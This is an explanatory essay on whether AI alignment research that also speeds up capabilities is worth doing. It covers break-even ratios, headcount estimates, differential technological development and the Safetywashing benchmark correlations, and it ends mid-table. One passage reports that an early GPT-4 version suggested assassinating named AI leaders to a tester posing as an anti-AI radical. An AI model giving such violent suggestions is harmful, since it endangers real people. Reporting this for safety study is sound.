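# The "one unit for one unit" argument: is alignment research worth doing if it also speeds up AI capabilities?

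## The argument and where it comes from

The "one unit for one unit" argument defends AI safety research that also makes AI systems more powerful. Suppose a team finds a better way to train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to follow instructions. The new model sticks to its task and refuses the requests its developer wants it to refuse, but it is also a better product. Customers pay more for it and programmers get more work done with it, which gives the company more money and more reason to build the next model. The team's safety work has therefore probably brought more powerful AI a little nearer. People who make the argument think this is a good trade because so few researchers work on safety that a unit of progress there is worth more than the unit of progress in capabilities that comes with it.

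### The terms

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, especially powerful ones, reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Capabilities research extends what AI systems can do. The two overlap heavily. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that a company builds for its own staff. If its answers come closer to what the company wants, the chatbot is better aligned and therefore more useful. A forum post, *Alignment and capabilities* (2023), gives a simpler example. A chess system's programmer intends it to win, so a system that wins more often is both better aligned and more capable.

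Some capabilities research looks easier to classify. A commenter under the chess post listed as examples faster chips, the software programmers use to run them, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The post's author doubted that even the chips were a clear case, arguing that GPT-4 does what users want more often than GPT-3 did mainly because OpenAI used more computing power.

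A model can also be obedient without being safe. Guest and colleagues recount that OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible, then to be harmless. When an outside tester with access to the earlier version posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating named leaders of the field. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but it followed instructions very well. Whether the team in the opening example has made anything safer depends partly on whose instructions the model follows.

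A safety project's capabilities externality is the capabilities progress it causes as a side effect. Guest and colleagues list four ways this can arise. The improved system may speed up AI research. The project may produce an insight that capabilities researchers can use. Somebody may deliberately divert money or equipment meant for alignment. The results may also make more people want to build powerful AI.

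Research that advances both alignment and capabilities is called "dual-use", which can be confusing because the term has an older meaning. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) points out that in the nuclear industry it describes technology that can be used for electricity or for bombs. Some writers on AI keep that meaning. For example, the position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* is about governments and others who might use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. The worry in the dispute over units is instead that honest commercial use of the instruction-following method is enough to bring dangerous AI closer, even if nobody misuses it.

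People in the field use "timeline" to mean the expected time until somebody builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) or some other dangerous level of AI. A shorter timeline counts as a harm because it leaves less time for everyone trying to get something done first. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, an essay from the current round of the dispute, gives the examples of campaigners for a pause in AI development, researchers raising money for a promising alignment technique, and engineers working on ways to verify how others use computing power. Most of these people will never hear of a given project that speeds up AI, but it leaves each of them slightly less time.

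Extra time is not valuable in itself, though. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how to pace AI development, in which one rule slows development to keep the risk of catastrophe at any given moment under a ceiling. When safety research was a quarter as productive as the model otherwise assumes, this rule raised the total probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points compared with going at full speed. Development slowed so much that a small monthly risk over many more months added up to a larger total risk. The result also depends on assumptions about how safety research works, but it suggests that the harm from losing a year depends on how much people would have done with it.

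### Three versions of the argument

A "unit" is an unspecified amount of research progress, usually thought of as one researcher's output over some period. The most cautious version of the argument requires a project to produce more alignment progress than capabilities progress, for example, two units for one.

In the one-for-one version of the argument, research advances alignment and capabilities by equal amounts, so the argument depends on a unit of alignment being worth more than a unit of capabilities. The reason given is that far fewer people work on alignment, so one more unit makes a bigger difference there.

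The most permissive version sets no fixed exchange rate and counts a project as worth doing if it improves the overall ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress. If the world produces one unit of alignment progress for every hundred units of capabilities progress, a project that yields one unit of alignment and fifty of capabilities improves the ratio and therefore qualifies. Hardly anyone would call such a project safety research if they saw it described without this calculation.

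In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, wrote down the "two units" wording to reject it. He presented it as something he had heard people say, but didn't name them. He objected that they were using up time that alignment needed.

Counting research in units predates the slogan. Gooen and Shovelain did it in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* in June 2015, seven years before Soares, using units they described as "not precisely defined" but directly comparable. Let G be the amount of research still needed to build an AGI of any kind, and F the amount still needed to build a friendly one, meaning one whose values people would favour. The AGI is friendly if the world completes F first and unfriendly if it completes G first. To break even, a project must deliver F/G units of friendly research for every unit of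 general research it gives away.

Gooen and Shovelain try this with F at 2,000 units and G at 20, which puts the break-even ratio at 100 to 1. A project that yields 20 units of friendly research and one of general research is ten times better than "two for one", but it still does harm. It raises the amount of friendly research left to do for each remaining unit of general research from 100 units to about 104 (1,980 against 19). In another example, F is 2,000 and G is 200, so the break-even ratio is 10 to 1. A mathematics paper at 11 to 1 passes, and a simulation of a rat at 6 to 1 fails.

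The numbers are invented, because Gooen and Shovelain wanted to set up the model and leave the estimates to others. With different numbers an even trade can be worthwhile. For example, if 50 units of friendly research and 100 of general research remained, a one-for-one project would help. The model also assumes that the outcome depends entirely on which total the world reaches first. Under the formula, whether a project helps depends on how much work remains on each side. The number of people now doing that work is not in the formula, which is awkward for an argument that starts from how few people do alignment research.

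Many researchers are nonetheless comfortable with some capabilities progress as a side effect. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) includes a survey of alignment researchers. The title refers to the possibility that aligning a system improves its performance instead of reducing it. About 70% of respondents disagreed that people should not do alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. Respondents also overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work. However, the first statement mentions only "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so a researcher could disagree with it and still reject all three versions of the argument.

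### Differential technological development

All three versions borrow from a more general principle about dangerous technology, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that the world probably cannot prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban would be fatal. But people do have some influence over how fast each technology arrives, and so over the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom therefore advised slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors first, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

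Two details of the 2002 essay fit poorly with how people have since used it. Bostrom called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral" for security, unless a responsible country makes them. A one-for-one project looks much like that, so the principle alone gives no reason to do it, and the extra value has to come from the premise about field size. Bostrom also put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth speeding up. He wrote that we must face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help with the other risks, for instance by shortening the gap between dangerous nanotechnology and a defence against it. The people who argue about units today, by contrast, mostly count faster AI as the harm.

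The academic treatment came twenty years later, in *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022). It took its model from climate policy, where governments have advanced low-emission technologies to limit the damage from older ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues announced it as, to their knowledge, the first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the idea but gives much the same advice, which is to delay or halt technologies that increase risk and to prefer technologies that defend against the risky ones, make them safer or replace them. The advice is for governments that fund research or regulate technology, for philanthropic funders and for companies.

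The advice works only for someone who can foresee what a technology will do and affect when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are "sometimes viable". They present the principle as one way to generate policy options, to be used alongside broader oversight of innovation.

One of the co-authors, Anders Sandberg, states the principle as "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg credits the idea to Bostrom's writing of 2014, though the 2002 essay already has both the term and the reasoning. He also surveys past bans, which tend to fail when a technology is cheap and easy to spread, when many people badly want it and when many parties have a say. In the 1990s, for example, the US government tried to hold back advanced encryption with export controls, which largely failed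 because computer code was so portable. Sandberg therefore puts more hope in speeding up protective technology than in stopping dangerous technology.

His example of a safety technology, one that modifies a risky technology to reduce its harm, is equipment that captures the carbon from a fossil-fuel power plant. Alignment research seems to belong in the same category, but better instruction-following makes a model a better product, whereas carbon capture does not make a plant better at generating power. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* calls alignment "a type of capability". The principle is clearest when the protective technology and the dangerous one are separate, as a vaccine and a weapon are, but in much alignment research they are not. Guest and colleagues restate the principle as a ratio, saying that society should aim for as much progress on safeguards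 as possible relative to progress on capabilities.

### Who has to judge

Researchers face this question when they choose a project. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* argues that doing nothing is almost never best, so researchers have to accept some dual use, but that they should sometimes turn down work that looks safe and worthwhile when considered narrowly.

The difficulty grows with a funder's budget. Guest and colleagues advise governments and foundations to start with the projects that reduce the most risk relative to the usefulness they add, since companies already have ample reason to pay for usefulness. A large funder will eventually fund all of those projects, and the next best one will reduce less risk for each unit of usefulness it adds.

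The question is hardest for staff at AI companies. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* (2023) grants that some techniques with good ratios may be easier to study from inside a company. It also predicts that people who join one to work on alignment will, by default, look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for something just good enough to defend to their acquaintances.

The question is more pressing in 2026 because companies use AI for a growing share of their own research and train their models directly for that work. The first of the four routes that Guest and colleagues list, in which the improved system itself speeds up research, is now more direct. A model that follows instructions better is also a better assistant to the people building its successor, and may be more useful to alignment researchers too.

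As a reply under *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* observes, most alignment work has side effects of some kind if it succeeds, so pointing one out does not settle whether the work is worth doing. Somebody has to weigh the side effects against the benefit. For the instruction-following method, that means first estimating how much alignment progress and how much capabilities progress it produces, and what ratio would break even. These estimates are meaningless until the person making them defines a unit. Since capabilities progress does its damage by shortening the timeline, that person then has to convert units into months and subtract the months that would have been lost anyway because another team was about to find the same method. If the hope is that the model will itself do alignment research, that benefit needs a separate estimate. The person then has to check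 whether they wanted the answer to be yes before deciding what to pursue and what to publish.

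## Working through the sum

The argument compares how much sooner the team's better instruction-following method brings a solution to alignment with how much sooner it brings AGI. The project helped if it gained more time on alignment than it lost on AGI. Rough figures for the two fields are enough to do the calculation, and with most of the figures people have proposed, the gain is much larger than the loss.

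### The break-even formula

Suppose the world produces *a* units of alignment progress and *c* units of capabilities progress a year, and needs a fixed total of each: one to solve alignment, the other to build AGI. A project that contributes *A* units of alignment saves everybody else the time they would have spent producing them, which is *A*/*a* years. If it also contributes *C* units of capabilities, AGI arrives *C*/*c* years sooner. The project helps if *A*/*a* is greater than *C*/*c*, which is the same as

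*A*/*C* > *a*/*c*

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. The smaller the alignment field is relative to the capabilities field, the lower this ratio is and the more capabilities progress a project can cause and still break even.

*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* gives a loose guess of 300 alignment workers and 300,000 AI workers in 2023. If a unit is one person's work for a year and everyone is equally productive, one unit of alignment work saves 1/300 of a year, or about 1.2 days. One unit of capabilities work loses 1/300,000 of a year, or under two minutes. The break-even ratio is therefore one unit of alignment to 1,000 units of capabilities.

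If the instruction-following project yielded five units of alignment and fifty of capabilities, it would bring alignment forward by six days and AGI by an hour and a half. The project would fail both the "two units for one" test and the less strict one-for-one test, but it would easily pass this one.

The sum also addresses the worry that a shorter timeline takes time from everyone. If AGI comes two minutes sooner, 300 alignment researchers lose about nine hours in total but gain a year of one person's work. Campaigners, policy staff and others would also have used those minutes, but if their time is worth as much as a researcher's, it would take 300,000 people to cancel the gain.

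### How many people work on each side

These figures are now old, and they were rough at the time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, also used 300 alignment researchers in 2023 but guessed that 100,000 or more people worked in machine learning research, because a single conference had drawn 30,000. That ratio is about 300 to 1. At OpenAI, by Aschenbrenner's count, about seven of roughly 400 staff worked on aligning systems too capable for humans to supervise, a ratio nearer 60 to 1.

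The safety field has grown since then. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical figure is double the author's estimate for 2022. To reach it, the author listed 70 organisations and estimated their staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, with an intuitive guess as the last step.

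A commenter under the analysis noticed that the figures for earlier years had always been revised upwards, and suggested that the current figure might be 50 to 100% too low. The author thought the added organisations and a simpler model explained part of the change. But not everyone on the list does alignment research. About 100 of the 600 work at organisations listed under evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do and how they behave.

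The analysis gives no comparable figure for capabilities. Another commenter estimated that the capabilities field was growing 30 to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety. At 35% a year, the capabilities field would have grown from 300,000 people in 2023 to about 550,000 by 2025. The break-even ratio would then be about 1 to 900, almost unchanged, even though the number of safety researchers had doubled.

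The most recent count is a rough estimate that covers only the leading companies, from Olson's (2026) newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That leaves about 28 other employees for each safety worker. If only these four companies' work mattered for either alignment or AGI, one unit of alignment would gain about a day and one unit of capabilities would lose 50 minutes.

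| Count | Safety or alignment | Capabilities | Capabilities workers per safety worker | Time gained by one alignment unit | Time lost to one capabilities unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2023 guess | 300 | 300,000 | 1,000 | 29 hours | 1.8 minutes |
| World, 2023, Aschenbrenner | 300 | 100,000 | 333 | 29 hours | 5.3 minutes |
| World, 2025, with capabilities growing 35% a year | 600 | 550,000 | about 900 | 15 hours | 1 minute |
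| Four leading companies, 2026 | 373 | about 10,600 | 28 | 23 hours | 50 minutes |

An even trade passes on every row, but a worse trade may not. Under the most permissive version of the argument, a project with one unit of alignment and fifty of capabilities was acceptable. On the 2023 guess, that project gains 29 hours and loses an hour and a half. On the company figures, it gains 23 hours and loses 41, so whether it is worth doing depends on whom one counts.

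None of these counts is solid. The 11,000 includes lawyers and salespeople, which makes the capabilities side look bigger than it is. "Safety" is even vaguer. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define the term, and that it could cover alignment research, policy, or trust and safety (dealing with abuse by users). The column also gives OpenAI roughly 200 safety staff, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 technical safety researchers there. OpenAI may have hired some people in the months between the two counts, but most of the gap must come from the definition. The 2025 analysis counted teams that work full-time on technical safety and acknowledged that many other employees might do some safety work.

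One could try to measure the research itself instead of staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* does this, but warns at the start that the share it measures has only a dubious connection to what its author wants to know.

### The gap and the ratio

So far the test has been whether a project gains more time than it loses. Scoring the same project another way can give the opposite answer.

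Suppose alignment needs another 30 years and AGI is 10 years away. A project brings alignment forward by two years and AGI by one, so alignment is now 28 years away and AGI nine. Alignment still comes 19 years too late, but the gap was 20 years before, which looks like progress. However, the ratio of alignment's remaining time to AGI's has risen from 3.0 to 3.11, which looks like a step back, because the project did a fifteenth of what remained on alignment and a tenth of what remained on AGI.

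Which measure is right depends on what else happens. If the world did nothing except projects like this one, ten of them would use up the whole timeline with alignment still ten years away. Closing the 20-year gap would take twenty. A plan made up entirely of projects that speed up both can succeed only if they bring alignment more than three years closer for every year they bring AGI closer. At four for one, for example, seven projects would leave alignment two years away and AGI three. Gooen and Shovelain use the same test, but with units instead of years.

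Now suppose that governments also delay AGI by 19.5 years. Without the two-for-one project, AGI arrives in 29.5 years and alignment in 30, just too late. With it, AGI arrives in 28.5 years and alignment in 28. The gap is the right measure here, because the project decides the outcome even though it made the ratio worse.

A commenter in a forum discussion worked out the case of a researcher who doesn't know how much work remains. As in Gooen and Shovelain's model, the outcome depends on whether the world finishes the necessary alignment research before the necessary capabilities research. The commenter assumed that everyone else produces the two kinds of research in a steady ratio. One project can then change the outcome only if the world would otherwise finish both at nearly the same time. In that case, the project helps if its ratio of alignment to capabilities research is higher than everyone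 else's.

That also removes an apparent conflict between the formulas. Gooen and Shovelain compare a project with the work remaining in alignment and in capabilities, whereas the break-even formula here uses the speed of work in each. In a close race, the two are due to finish together, so the work remaining is in the same proportion as the speeds, and both formulas give the same answer. Otherwise, the answers can differ enormously. In Gooen and Shovelain's first example, a project needs to produce 100 units of alignment for each unit of capabilities, while under the headcounts of 2023 it needs only one for every 1,000. Anyone who relies on headcounts is in effect assuming that the race will be close.

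*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* instead compares how much a technique shortens the timeline with how much it improves the chance of success, and advises against reducing this to a yes or no. Its example is RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. People had argued over whether RLHF was an alignment or a capabilities technique. The post argues that it is both, and that the real criticism is its poor ratio. RLHF helps a lot with the kind of alignment a company needs to sell a product, and much less with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

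The post measures the chance of success, which avoids a weakness of counting units of research. A team might publish a lot of sound alignment work and barely change the odds of a good outcome. But nobody can work out the chance of success by counting researchers.

### Two formal models

A comment under the post links to two attempts to make this kind of reasoning exact. One is Gooen and Shovelain's paper, which contains a second model besides the test for single projects. This model calculates how much a "venture" must produce each year to make sure a friendly AGI comes first, given what everyone else is doing. A venture can be one group or several together.

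Let *r* be the break-even ratio of the first model, F/G. The friendly total fills up first only if the world's yearly output of friendly research is more than *r* times its yearly output of general research. Subtract what the outside world produces and the venture's own target is

friendly research needed per year = *r* × (outside general research + the venture's leaked general research) − outside friendly research

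Some invented rates show how demanding this is. Suppose *r* is 10, as in the earlier example with 2,000 units of friendly research and 200 of general research remaining, and the outside world produces 10 units of general research and one of friendly research a year. A venture that leaks nothing must produce more than 99 units of friendly research a year, over 99 times as much as the rest of the world. If it leaks one unit of general research a year, it must produce more than 109.

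A venture that produces 50 units a year and leaks nothing has a perfect ratio but still finishes too late, because the world completes the general research in 20 years and needs about 39 for the friendly research. Gooen and Shovelain called the numbers in their example "a bit depressing". They noted that much AI work happens privately inside companies, and that friendly research might be easier per unit because the field has done so little of it.

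Commenters challenged two of the assumptions. One expected that friendly AI might reduce to an ordinary AI problem. Researchers would first find a general recipe for turning capable AI into friendly AI, which would take less work than building AGI. Projects in that stage could speed up capabilities a good deal and still be worth doing. In the second stage, researchers would build the capabilities that the recipe needs. The commenter expected this to make it possible to build an unfriendly AGI before a friendly one, so the same kind of project would no longer be worth doing.

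Another commenter doubted that the first AGI settles everything. If people have a long time to work on an AGI while it develops, it matters much less which of the two totals is reached first.

The other model uses a map instead of fixed totals. *State space of x-risk trajectories* (Shovelain and Kristoffersson, 2020) represents the world as a point whose horizontal coordinate is its distance from unfriendly AI and whose vertical coordinate is its distance from friendly AI. The point moves as technology advances, and a project changes its path. Whichever coordinate reaches zero first determines the future.

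The map helps to locate disagreements. Two funders may agree on how far a research programme would bend the path but disagree about funding it, because one of them thinks the world starts so close to unfriendly AI that the bend would come too late. Shovelain and Kristoffersson also want to use probabilities instead of a single starting point and path, since nobody knows where the world is or how it will move. They expect the movement to be uneven, with a few insights causing large shifts and slow stretches between them.

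However, they leave open what "distance" means, which is the most important choice. Their candidates are working hours, bits of information, computing time, calendar time and probability. The example of 30 and 10 years shows that a project can look good or bad depending on how one measures the remaining distance.

A reader of the article drew a funding rule from it. If friendly AI is 100 steps away and unfriendly AI is 10, a funder should turn down any project that gains fewer than 10 steps towards the first for each step towards the second. The funder should also turn down any project with a 1% or greater chance of moving the world 10 steps towards unfriendly AI, the whole remaining distance. An ordinary ratio doesn't capture this second condition, because a project might have an excellent average and still have a small chance of disaster. Projects that pass both tests would be much rarer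 than projects that are merely better than the rest of the field.

### Training programmes, and whether a better ratio is enough

People who run training programmes do the same sum with people instead of units. MATS, a programme for aspiring alignment researchers, was criticised on the grounds that some of the people it trained would end up building more capable AI. MATS's reply, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023), estimates that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety is worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. Kidd's reasons are that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation that don't matter much here, and that safety has more easy problems left.

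That claim is far more modest than 1,000 to 1. Kidd compared typical people instead of dividing by the size of each field. In a 2026 discussion, someone from MATS revised the estimate to about 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, while allowing that 10 "isn't crazy". People close to the programme have therefore given estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more, all well below the ratio based on worldwide headcounts from 2023.

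Another participant in that discussion gave an example with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 more people into each field, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. The participant thought an even split was a very pessimistic assumption. In a survey of MATS alumni, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI, 29% were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities.

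If research speed is proportional to headcount, the invented programme makes alignment research 50% faster and capabilities research 5% faster. In the world where alignment needs 30 years and AGI needs 10, alignment would then take 20 years and AGI about nine and a half. The gap shrinks from 20 years to about ten and a half, and the ratio falls from 3.0 to 2.1. The programme succeeds on both measures, but alignment is still solved more than ten years after AGI arrives.

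Some critics object to the whole approach on the grounds that a better ratio of alignment to capabilities isn't enough for survival. Taken alone, the objection doesn't show that the programme was a mistake. A step can be worth taking without being enough, and another group might supply the missing ten years. But the objection does count against anyone who treats a passing score as a plan for survival. It also changes the advice for someone who thinks that alignment research has no realistic chance of finishing and that only an unforeseen stroke of luck could help. That person should want as much time as possible for the luck to arrive, so the only part of the sum that matters to them is the half-year the programme lost.

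The split between safety and capabilities workers in the invented figures is also too simple. One reply in the discussion argued that techniques for making today's models behave as intended may speed up capabilities without leading to techniques that work on much stronger systems. If so, some of the 500 people counted under safety should be counted under capabilities instead.

A typical graduate is a poor guide to a programme's effect if one graduate in a thousand founds a company that speeds up the whole field. Another participant suggested that, on a loose reading, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all owe their founding to earlier efforts to get people working on AI risk. If those companies count, the efforts have probably done strong net harm so far. The reply was that anyone who counts consequences that broadly must also credit those efforts with the wider movement to prevent an AI catastrophe.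 Neither side estimated the size of these effects.

### The premises

The result of 1.2 days against two minutes depends on five premises.

- Units are comparable. The formula never exchanges a unit of alignment directly for a unit of capabilities, since it divides each by its own field's yearly output. But the project's alignment work has to be the same sort of thing as the work of the other 300 researchers, and its capabilities work the same sort of thing as everyone else's. Whether anyone can measure such units is a separate problem.
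- Progress adds up in a straight line. The last unit has to save as much time as the first, and the work has to divide among any number of people, which fails for research whose steps must follow one another. As one forum commenter observed, nobody believes that if 1,000 people can build a power plant in a given time, a million could build it a thousand times faster.
- Headcount measures speed. This was doubtful even when people did all the work, as Kidd's remark about image generation implies. It is more doubtful now that AI agents write code for researchers. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month as of October 2026. A company's research could speed up a good deal without a single new employee.
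- The project is average in its relevance to AGI. Alignment researchers choose problems because they expect them to matter for very powerful systems, so their by-products may matter more than the average AI paper. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* guesses that on one such problem the effective crowd is about ten people, and if AGI had to wait for that problem, a year's work would bring it forward by five weeks instead of two minutes. One writer who had argued that so small a field could hardly speed up AI even on purpose later withdrew the argument, because it can't hold in the very cases where the field is effective enough to solve alignment.
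- Both effects are counterfactual, meaning that neither would have happened without the project. If either would have come soon anyway, the sum overstates it.

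## Deciding what counts as a unit

The five units of alignment and fifty of capabilities in the sum were made-up figures. Replacing them with real ones would require listing the effects of the instruction-following method, sorting them into alignment and capabilities, and measuring each. The sorting is hard because the categories overlap. Suppose the method raises the share of requests the model follows from 70% to 90%. Counting that improvement as both alignment and capabilities makes the project one for one by definition, while counting it as only one of them decides the answer in advance.

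### Whether the words fit research at all

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argues that the terms "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems well but research poorly. A system's skills at different tasks tend to improve together, so it makes sense to talk about its general capabilities separately from the goals it uses them for. A piece of research, however, has effects nobody planned. For example, scalable oversight, which helps people supervise models on tasks too hard for them to check unaided, can catch misbehaviour but can also produce better training data. In one experiment, language models acting as critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had passed as flawless.

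Ngo adds that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is extremely hard, regards most existing research as useless or harmful. Paul Christiano has defended RLHF, which he worked on. Two people could therefore agree on everything a project did and still disagree on whether it helped alignment at all.

Ngo also thinks, like Kidd, that most machine learning research has little to do with AGI. Ngo calls it applications research and counts it as neither alignment nor capabilities. If nine in ten of the 300,000 AI workers in the 2023 guess did applications research, excluding them would change the break-even ratio from one to 1,000 to one to 100.

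Ngo proposes sorting research by two other properties. One is whether it aims to improve a model's average behaviour or to prevent its worst behaviour, which may be rare. The other is how much it seeks to understand the model's internal cognition, instead of just getting the model to work or studying how it behaves. Ngo gives an example for each combination.

| | Average case | In between | Worst case |
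|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Building larger models | RLHF | Resistance to deliberate attacks |
| Science of behaviour | Study of training algorithms | Scalable oversight | AI control (keeping a model safe to use even if it is misaligned) |
| Science of cognition | Finding where a network represents a given concept | Working out a network's internal mechanisms | Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) |

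Research near the top left then counts as capabilities research and research near the bottom right as alignment research, with a spectrum between them. Ngo admits that the placement is subjective and later agreed that feasibility should count too. The instruction-following method belongs near RLHF, fairly close to the capabilities corner. That position describes what kind of work it is but doesn't measure how much it contributes. A poor paper on agent foundations is as close to the alignment corner as a brilliant one.

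A commenter preferred to define alignment research by its purpose, as research whose main goal is to work out how to make AIs aligned. By that definition, the team in the opening example does alignment research regardless of how its method affects sales. The commenter argued that people usually state their motives and that researchers can judge their own motives more easily than the distant effects of their work.

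Ngo objected that training a frontier model purely to study its alignment would then count as alignment research. Ngo also pointed to Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. Nobody can tell from Olah's papers how much of the motive is concern about AI and how much is curiosity about neural networks. The commenter replied that funders should look at whether a proposal is useful for alignment, not at the applicant's intentions. Anyone counting units by that standard would again have to judge the effects of the research.

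People disagree about the effects of even famous work. Ngo thinks Olah has done more for alignment than almost anyone, while another participant in the same discussion called Olah's work approximately irrelevant to alignment.

Dividing capabilities progress into finer categories might help. The forum post *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* objects to reducing so much to two quantities, and it separates improvements within the current approach to AI from discoveries of a new one. An interpretability tool might help engineers adjust an existing design, or it might show them a much better design. The post guesses that most interpretability research is of little use for small adjustments, because engineers already try them faster than the tools can help, but it is less sure about new designs. Both kinds of progress would go into the sum as "capabilities", though discovering a new approach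 could matter far more.

### What a result unlocks

Even if everyone agreed on the categories, the value of a result would depend on what other people could build with it. Charlie Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* illustrates this with a game based on a technology tree, a chart in which each technology makes others easier to reach. Some technologies at the far end are marked yellow because they lead to superintelligent AI that turns out well, and others are marked red because they lead to superintelligent AI that turns out badly. As soon as anyone unlocks one of either colour, the hastiest researchers start building it. The player wants the world to reach a yellow technology before a red one.

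The other players complicate this. Some want to unlock as much as possible out of curiosity, some want a profitable technology, and some rush towards the nearest superintelligence, whatever its colour. A few want the same thing as the player but are hard to coordinate with. Steiner advises a strong player to take the shortest path to yellow that avoids red, and a weak player to predict where the main line of research is heading and work on whatever will favour yellow once it gets there.

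Suppose a result is the last thing missing for a red technology and one of four things missing for a yellow one. If all the players are careful, they will leave the red technology alone, and the result will be a quarter of the remaining work on the yellow one. If one player is reckless, publishing the result loses the game. If researchers have already found the other three things, the result completes both technologies at once, and the outcome depends on who builds faster. The paper reporting the result has the same content in each case, so studying the paper alone cannot establish how many units it is worth.

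Steiner calls a technology good if being given it would raise the player's chance of winning, given the state of the game and how the others play, and bad if it would lower that chance. A dual-use technology is an important step towards both good and bad ones. This differs from calling a project dual-use because it advances both alignment and capabilities. People usually judge alignment and capabilities by today's models, and a gain there has no fixed connection with the chance of winning.

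Neither meaning covers deliberate misuse. According to *Position*, the 2026 paper on censorship, China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer. About half concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. A company can train a model to refuse those prompts with the same methods that stop it from giving bomb-making instructions. A better method would therefore help censors. It would still look excellent in the sum, as some alignment progress with no capabilities progress, because the sum leaves out harms unrelated to the timeline.

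Steiner also separates research on alignment itself from research on something that alignment needs. The instruction-following method is an example of the first kind, and other people want it for the same reason the team does, which is that it makes a model do as it is told. Steiner finds this somewhat reassuring, since a method good enough to make bad AI feasible is presumably good enough for good AI too. The danger is that it makes larger models more profitable before anyone knows how to build them safely. Work on robustness, meaning reliable behaviour on unusual inputs, may be only one part of a plan for alignment, and someone else can use it to make a model work in new areas while ignoring the rest. Steiner worries less about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that makes an entirely new ability possible.

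The chart would make all this manageable, but Steiner acknowledges that nobody has it, so researchers rely on rules of thumb and on things they can measure now.

### Measuring safety against capabilities

Dan Hendrycks, of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside proposed such a rule in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They argued that a project should improve safety relative to general capabilities, and that researchers should show by experiment that it does.

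Hendrycks and Woodside illustrated the rule with image classifiers, which label pictures. A safe classifier should notice when a picture shows something it was never trained to recognise. More accurate classifiers are generally better at this, so a team can make "safety progress" just by building a more accurate classifier. However, if the trend continued to perfect accuracy, the detection score would still reach only about 88%. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore want safety researchers to improve detection at a given level of accuracy, instead of relying on gains in accuracy.

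The result depends heavily on what counts as a general capability. Hendrycks and Woodside include helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, so the improvement from seven requests in ten to nine in ten would count as capabilities progress. Only the method's other effects, such as more reliable refusals, could count as safety. They also divide truthfulness, treating accurate beliefs as a capability and reporting those beliefs honestly, with the right degree of confidence, as safety. They allow that advancing capabilities for the sake of safety might some day be acceptable, but they thought more than a dozen areas of research could avoid doing so.

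*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks also worked on, applied this thinking to safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The study took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. It then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capabilities score.

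Next they ranked the same models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They used a Spearman correlation, where 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship and −100% means the reverse order. They scored each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

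| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
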